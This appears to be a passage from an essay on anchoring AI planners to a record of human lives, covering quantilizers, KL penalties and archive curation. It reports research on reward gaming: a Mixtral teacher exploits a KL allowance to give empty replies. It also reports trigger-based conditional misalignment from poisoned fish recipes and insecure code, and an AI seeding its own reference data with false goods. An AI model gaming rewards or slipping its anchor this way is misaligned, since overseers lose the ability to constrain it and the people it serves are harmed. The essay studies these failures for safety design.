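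Filtering also helped in that study, because a list of banned words removed many texts that the native speakers considered stereotyped or inappropriate. They still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to be stereotyped, though they hardly agreed on which ones. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats the value of quality filters as an open question and notes that the developers of several large collections chose not to use one.

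A curator could repeat the mistake made in filtering GPT-3's training data by collecting admired biographies and training a filter to keep lives that resemble them. The filter would tend to keep people who wrote like the subjects of those biographies. Ordinary people are already scarce in the archive, so each one the filter removed would further reduce the archive's effective sample size.

### How far text can stand in for lives

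The experiments on toxicity don't show what would happen if a curator removed lives that went badly. The toxicity of a forum post lies in what its writer says, but a labourer's life may be bad because of what other people did to him. A filter for toxic language could keep a slaveholder's courteous letters and delete a man's account of being whipped.

These results give better support to a more general claim, that a model learns less about whatever its training data leaves out. This probably applies to lives too, since a wellbeing classifier would be a similar kind of model. The results are weaker evidence for the best share of bad examples, because the 10% figure comes from models that are very small by current standards, trained on one forum and judged mainly by how well steering worked. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

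The experiment would also be harder to run with records of lives. Researchers can download billions of words of abuse from a forum, but perhaps only a hundred detailed records of labourers survive. They can count toxic sentences with an imperfect automatic test, whereas they would need people to judge whether a new classifier had become better at recognising a bad life.

### Why an imitation can't rule things out

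Missing lives can also weaken the anchor. A quantilizer that draws from the archive can never pick a life that isn't in it, but a model trained on the archive assigns some probability to almost any life it can describe. If the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a life that nobody has lived, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws from the model could pick that life as much as 1% of the time.

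A KL penalty has a related problem, because training a model to imitate people makes it cover what they do but doesn't stop it from also covering things they would never do. Suppose trusted clerks never forge documents, but a model trained on their work gives forgery a 1% probability. The clerks' behaviour diverges from the model's predictions by only about 0.01 nats, so the model looks like a good imitation. An AI that copies the model exactly, forging 1% of the time, incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the clerks is infinite.

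Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell prove a stronger result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what people will do by averaging over many hypotheses about how they behave. Each hypothesis is a computer program. Shorter programs start with more weight, and a program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the record. The argument goes as follows:

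1. Take any event that has never happened in the record, such as machines taking over all paid work.
2. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that matches it exactly until the event happens, and then switches to getting a nearly maximal score by any means.
3. The record can't favour one over the other, because they differ only after an event that it doesn't contain.
4. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the score and the switch. If these are simple, it starts with a reasonable share of the first program's weight.
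5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to score-maximizing behaviour, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. An AI held close to the imitator can adopt that behaviour at a limited cost.

If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the first one's weight. The penalty for switching to the new behaviour is then at most 20 × ln(2), or about 14 nats. This penalty applies only once, however long the AI goes on acting that way, because its own actions soon shift the imitator's weight to the second program.

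According to the theorem, whenever something unprecedented happens, there is a policy with a nearly maximal expected score whose total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how much code it takes to describe the event, the score and the policy's target score, but not on how trustworthy the people were or how long the AI will act.

More data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the record grows, the simplest event it lacks becomes harder to describe, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous collections of driving data.

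Nobody can say how many nats a real system would need, because one part of the theorem's description is hard to estimate. That part combines the target score with the probability of everything that has happened so far. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that if even an ideally careful reasoner has this problem, more careful learning systems may not escape it.

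By the same reasoning, a good but unprecedented pattern, such as a society where hardly any child dies, should incur only a small penalty, because the imitator gives simple patterns a non-negligible probability even when they are new. The anchor then does little to separate real improvements from false goods, so the choice depends mostly on the classifier's score.

### The teacher who stopped talking

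Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. An AI built on another copy wrote a teacher's lines, and its reward was a small model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers limited the teacher's total departure from the original Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats over the conversation.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then usually gave empty replies too, and the rating model scored each one a neutral 0.5, which was high enough to make them worthwhile. The teacher also reduced the spacing between lines to fit in more of them. The first few empty replies used most of the allowance. After that, Mixtral predicted that they would continue, so each further one used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time.

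The silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance, even though the allowance per word was smaller. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

The experiment shows that an AI can use a small allowance to turn an imitation towards a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on behavior being simple because it maximizes the reward, but the silence was simple for another reason. The researchers also did only seven training runs, and they discarded one because the teacher had learned too little.

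The person sedated into permanent contentment is a worrying parallel. Every day of that life is the same, so it takes very little code to describe. Once a planner had got through the first few days, a model of human lives might predict more days like them.

### When famine becomes unprecedented

Curation could make this problem worse, though that is an inference and not part of the theorem. If a curator deletes every life that included a famine, a failed harvest becomes an easily described event that never happens in the record. The full archive would have shown that when harvests failed, some people shared food, some hoarded it and many left. Without those lives, the imitator has only indirect evidence about how people behave in a famine, and hypotheses in which they suddenly do something simple and terrible lose no weight.

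In an invented example, the simplest unprecedented event takes 30 bits to describe in the full record and 10 bits after curation. If the rest of the description stays the same, the limit on the penalty for switching falls by 20 bits, or about 14 nats. The theorem implies that even a full record always lacks some fairly simple event. But deleting whole kinds of situation seems more harmful than losing the same number of lives at random, because a random loss would probably leave some famines in.

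The deleted lives also include those of people who behaved well in terrible conditions, such as a doctor who stayed in a besieged city. Her life may have gone badly for her, but it is some of the best evidence of what a decent person does in such conditions.

### An imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a more pessimistic one that Cohen designed with Hutter and Neel Nanda in 2022. It keeps only the hypotheses that are reasonably plausible given the record, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

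Suppose three plausible hypotheses describe what a farmer would do when the harvest fails:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share the stored grain | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Sell some land | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Seize a neighbour's grain | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator has a 50% chance of sharing and a 20% chance of selling land, and it asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. It never seizes the grain, because one plausible hypothesis gives that zero probability. An equally weighted average of the three hypotheses would give seizure a probability of nearly 7%.

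If the true description of how people behave is among the plausible hypotheses, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than the true one. An AI that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within 10 nats of the people. If those people would never do something, the AI can't do it either. Designers can make it very likely that the true description stays among the hypotheses by keeping more of them. The imitator then sends more requests for help, though these become rare over time.

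Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models might approximate the list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Cohen and colleagues also expect their method to limit how far an AI could surpass people.

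With this imitator, a thinner record should lead to more queries to humans instead of more freedom for the AI. If the curator had deleted the famines, the plausible hypotheses would predict different behavior during a famine, and the imitator would query a human. But the people who lived through most of history's famines are dead, and whoever answered for them might never have gone hungry.

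## Designs that use bad lives without reproducing them

Designers could keep bad lives in the archive and control how the AI uses them. They could label these lives, use them to set minimum levels of health and freedom, add better lives as people live them, or give the AI extra examples of good lives. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on a collection of lives, but researchers have tested labels and extra good examples on language models.

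### Labelling the bad lives

A model trained on an unlabelled archive learns to produce cruelty and kindness in roughly the same proportions as the archive. If the archive is labelled, the model can learn about both and still produce only whichever its users ask for.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version on models with 124 million parameters. An automatic classifier scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Deleting the worst documents also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. The markers didn't make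 the model safe from deliberate provocation. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out bad text, the scores were still rising after ten rounds.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines labels with rewriting in models of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. As the finished model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The researchers also rewrote unsafe pages as educational text, wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and turned them into moral lessons. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken a model's safety training.

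| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With tags and the search procedure as well | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst, probably because it had never learned to respond to anything unsafe. Timing mattered too, since about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers added tags only during later training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that the search procedure was safest when the safety data came in at the start.

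Rewriting a record of lives would be riskier. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote describes a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and the opening of their conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A curator would do better to leave the record intact and attach an explanation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes this approach with web text, keeping harmful documents and pairing them with written reflections.

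The same paper shows how unreliable automatic labels can be. Another language model rechecked 975 documents that the project's classifier had rated as severely harmful. It confirmed that rating for 2.7% and judged 61% harmless, including safety data sheets and computer code. A similar classifier might label a doctor's case notes as the record of a bad life because they are full of injuries.

Labelling lives as good or bad lets the model learn from the bad ones, but it doesn't by itself preserve the quantilizer's guarantee. Asking the model only for lives labelled "good" weakens that guarantee as much as deleting the bad ones would. Designers who keep the labelled lives can still use the whole record as the anchor if they add up each life's probability under both labels, weighted by how common each label is, and use the labels only to train the wellbeing classifier.

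### Poisoned fish recipes

A model that learns to separate good behaviour from bad may also learn when to switch between them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions about other subjects. But when the researchers changed the road trip in one of those questions to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful, and the harm was not limited to poisoned food.

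Insecure computer code had a stronger effect. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o almost never gave harmful answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the researchers asked it to format them like code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not reliably remove the problem.

The method closest to labelling is inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request, and then leaving the request out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that this stopped misbehaviour on standard questions, but prompts that resembled the request could still trigger it, even when they meant the opposite. Training the model on its own answers, or on answers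 that included reasoning, reduced this triggering but did not eliminate it.

These experiments were small and artificial, and they trained models to do harm rather than to read about it. Still, they suggest that an AI trained on a labelled archive might treat people well in every ordinary test, then act like the landowner when someone mentions a debt, a harvest and a family with nowhere to go. So reviewers should test it in situations that resemble the labelled lives.

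### A minimum for everyone

Bad lives can also show what people need protection from. Designers could set minimum levels of health, freedom and income and forbid the AI to choose a future in which anyone falls below them, instead of having it copy a typical life.

The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, is a model for this. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum lists ten things people should be able to do or be, such as live in good health, form friendships and take part in politics. She argues that governments owe everyone a minimum level of each, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a more practical method, which the United Nations uses to measure poverty. The UN checks households for ten deprivations, such as malnutrition, unsafe water and too little schooling, and counts people as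 poor if their weighted deprivations add up to at least a third of the total.

Records of bad lives help in choosing the minimums. The bonded labourers' accounts show that an income threshold isn't enough, since a labourer could have enough to eat and still be unable to leave. A minimum level of freedom for everyone affected would rule out the landowner's household, however high his own score.

The safety guarantee depends on whether designers apply the minimums before or after ranking lives. Suppose 30% of recorded lives meet every minimum. If a quantilizer with q = 0.05 draws from only those lives, each can become up to 1/(0.30 × 0.05), or about 67, times as likely as in the record. If the quantilizer first ranks the full record and then rejects any life in the top 5% that falls below a minimum, the limit is 1/(0.05 × 0.90), or about 22, when 90% of the top lives pass. With no minimums,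 the limit is 20.

Minimums don't replace an anchor, because false goods can satisfy them. The permanently sedated person is fed, safe and free of pain, and he falls below a minimum only if freedom is measured by what he could actually do. An AI could also aim only to get people over the threshold. With $100 a day to give away and a poverty line of $3.00, it could lift 1,000 people from $2.90 to the line, or 50 people from $1.00. Counting the people below the line favours helping the 1,000, although the 50 are much poorer. In a famine, it may be impossible to keep everyone above every minimum, so the designers also need a rule for whom to help first.

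### Adding lives as people live them

A fixed archive gets older every year. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. It calls for continual updates as social norms and research change, but acknowledges that this conflicts with keeping a system's values stable enough to resist manipulation.

Updating the reference distribution would let an AI follow people into new ways of living. If one country worked out how to care for its old people much better than any before it, the distribution could include that country, and an AI could then help others do the same.

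The danger comes when the AI has shaped the lives that enter. Suppose one life in 10,000 is a false good, and the designers replace 10% of the collection's weight at each revision with lives the AI has chosen. With q = 0.05, the AI may choose false goods 20 times as often as they occur. After one revision, their share could be

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.029%

That is nearly three times what it was. It could reach 2% after five revisions and 6% after six. From then on, false goods could fill the entire top 5%, even though the designers never changed q and each revision replaced only a tenth of the weight.

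The new lives may also be less varied. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. People's reports may not reveal this loss of variety, because an AI that shapes their lives can also shape what they want.

Designers could limit the total weight of lives the AI has influenced. To keep such lives from making up more than 20% of the top 5%, they would have to cap those lives at 1% of the collection. This cap would slow revision, and waiting for people to finish their lives would slow it further. Designers could instead admit new lives only from communities the AI doesn't influence, but there may soon be few of those.

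### Extra weight for good examples

Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to add good material to training data as well as remove bad material. They suggest including more cooperative conversations and more ethical traditions from different cultures, partly so that one group, such as AI researchers in San Francisco, doesn't set the standard for everyone. They would have models write more examples where natural ones are scarce.

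The best evidence for this comes from text about AI systems, not people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked whether an AI assistant would take a good or a bad action in thousands of high-stakes situations. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On questions that the new documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

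Much of the benefit survived later training, and scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of initial training produced most of the improvement, so late changes may work better for good examples than they did for warning tags. After later training, a model given extra documents about badly behaved AI also chose fewer bad actions than the ordinary model. This fits the finding that text from an abusive forum made models easier to correct.

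Giving good lives extra weight in a reference distribution has a similar but milder effect than deleting the others. If a tenth of lives count as good and each gets ten times its usual weight, their probability grows by a factor of 10/1.9, or about 5.3, after normalization. Deleting the others would make it grow tenfold. With weighting, every other life keeps about half its probability, so famines remain in the record. But anything wrongly counted as good in the favoured lives also becomes 5.3 times as common. Examples written by a model are also not lives that anyone has lived.

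Someone also has to choose the good examples. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that designers could push people towards a narrow set of values while calling it help. They want filters that can tell moral depth from politeness, which the slaveholder's letters also had. Such filters would be hard to automate.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Knowledge of bad lives | Accurate labels on every record | Labels are wrong or become triggers |
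| Minimum levels | The people who are worst off | Agreement on the levels, and reliable measurements | The AI leaves people just above the line, or finds false goods there |
| New lives | Room for improvement | Long delays | The AI fills the collection with its own mistakes |
| Extra good examples | Good behaviour in the trained model | Agreement on whose examples to use | False goods gain weight |

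The designs suit different parts of a system, so using them together seems better than picking one. Labels belong in the classifier's training data, and minimum levels in the rules about what the AI may choose. Extra good examples can teach a model how to behave, but the anchor should probably keep the weights of the actual record and change only through slow, checked revisions.

### Would a reference from 1900 allow women to vote?

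A reviewer can test a reference distribution by building one from data before a chosen year and checking whether later improvements could have been chosen from it. Suppose each entry is a country as it was in 1900, weighted by population. Women could vote in national elections only in New Zealand, which had about 800,000 of the world's 1.6 billion people and so has a weight of 0.05%. Even if the classifier ranked New Zealand first, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would choose it only 0.05%/5%, or 1%, of the time. Choosing it every time would require a KL divergence from the reference distribution of ln(2,000), or about 7.6 nats.

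The table repeats the calculation for other years and for a child death rate of 4%. It assumes, for illustration, that countries with 5% of the world's people had reached that rate by 1950.

| Last year of data | Improvement | Weight in the reference | Highest chance at q = 0.05 | KL cost of certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1890 | Women vote nationally | 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| 1900 | Women vote nationally | 0.05% | 1% | 7.6 nats |
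| 1950 | Women vote nationally | Over 50% | 100% | Under 0.7 nats |
| 1900 | 4% of children die | 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| 1950 | 4% of children die | 5% | 100% | 3.0 nats |

The reference from 1900 fails both tests. Weighting countries equally would help with the vote. If there were 100 countries, New Zealand would have 1% of the weight, and the highest chance would rise to 20%. Equal weighting wouldn't help with child deaths, because no country had yet brought its rate down to 4%.

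A reviewer should also check whether the reference excludes disasters, since an anchor loose enough to admit everything would pass a test containing only improvements. In 1900, agents of Belgium's King Leopold II were taking hostages and burning villages in the Congo Free State to force people to collect rubber. At least ten times as many people lived there as in New Zealand, so the anchor would give that regime at least ten times the weight of women voting in New Zealand. If designers made q small enough to guarantee New Zealand's place, the Congo's weight would not keep it out either, and only the classifier's score would separate the two.

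The classifier therefore needs the same test. Ratings from people in 2026 would already contain the answer, because nearly everyone now takes women's right to vote for granted. Many people in 1900 opposed it, including some women, and a classifier trained on their judgements might have ranked New Zealand low. Language models trained only on old text could stand in for those raters, though they would mostly reflect the views of people who published.

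### Changing the lives and checking the curators

Another test is to change the population or the period and see which decisions change. A reviewer might have the planner make the same 200 decisions three times, first with a reference based on everyone ever born, then with one based on the last two centuries, and then with one that weights every country equally. If 170 decisions are the same all three times, people can concentrate on the other 30, which depend on which lives the reference includes or how it weights them. The 170 could still be wrong, because all three references could leave out the same people.

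Reviewers can test curation by planting convincing false goods in the archive without telling the curators which records they are. They could model these on records from the 1940s, when doctors recorded many lobotomy patients as improved because they had become calm and easy to look after. Suppose a reviewer plants 200 such records, the curators keep 21% of all lives, and 30 planted records (15%) survive. The 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true survival rate is probably below 21%, which would mean that curation reduced the share of false goods. With only 50 records, the margin would be about 10 points, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether curation had helped. Passing the test shows only that the curators catch the kinds of false good that somebody thought to plant, and the reviewer must remove the surviving planted records afterwards.

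People from groups that left few records should review the verdicts too. Disabled people could read a sample of lives involving disability, and the descendants of bonded labourers could read estate records. The reviewers should see both the lives the curators kept and the lives they removed, without being told which are which. If reviewers would restore 30% of the removed lives from their own group but only 5% of those from other groups, the curators have probably misjudged that group. The reviewers can't speak for the dead, and they will sometimes disagree. Designers should record those disagreements as a range of scores rather than an average, and give the reviewers the power to block a verdict so that designers can't consult them and then ignore them.

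### If the best futures have no precedent

A reference distribution could pass all these tests and still hold people back. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as valuable as the best feasible one. The essay isn't about anchoring, but if they are right, an AI tied to past lives would probably miss most of what is possible.

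As part of their argument, they write that most people since the start of farming have lived amid a moral catastrophe, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims didn't see it as wrong. They think the same is true today. If we drew a reference distribution from these societies, we would be treating their worst mistakes as normal.

They also suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum, so one serious flaw can ruin it. In their simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

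Anchoring does better in this model than it first appears to. If past societies varied in the same way and the classifier ranked them correctly, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would choose societies worth about 0.22 on average. That is seven times the overall average and close to half of 0.48, so it almost counts as mostly great. The objection therefore depends on the best futures lying outside the range of past societies.

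Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to think they do. On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. A collection of lives lived on Earth would miss almost all of that value. Other views limit how much value humanity can add, and on some of these a happy, free and peaceful Earth might be nearly as good as any possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views hard to defend, though they admit their own conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. Anyone who accepts a low limit has much less to lose from an anchor.

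The best reply is that the anchor can be temporary. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could use the universe's resources at a steady rate for a billion years, waiting a century would lose one ten-millionth of their value. So even on the views that imply a permanent anchor would lose the most value, a short one would lose little and seems worthwhile if it prevents some irreversible mistakes.

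Delay has a greater downside if someone else isn't waiting. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first period of space settlement could determine who controls nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach, and that it might begin within decades. An anchored AI could lose the race to settle space to an AI without an anchor. Its designers would then have given up their chance to influence the result, and the world would be no safer. A temporary anchor therefore works much better if the other powerful systems have one too.

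The anchor also has to be temporary. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss what longer reflection would teach. An anchor that expires automatically could release an AI whose classifier still mistakes sedation for happiness. One that stays until people remove it may never be removed, because those people may have grown up in a world that the AI arranged and be content with it. The second option seems safer, because people can correct an overlong delay more easily than an irreversible mistake. But designers should set the conditions for release before the AI has had much influence, and let people outside its influence judge whether the AI has met them.
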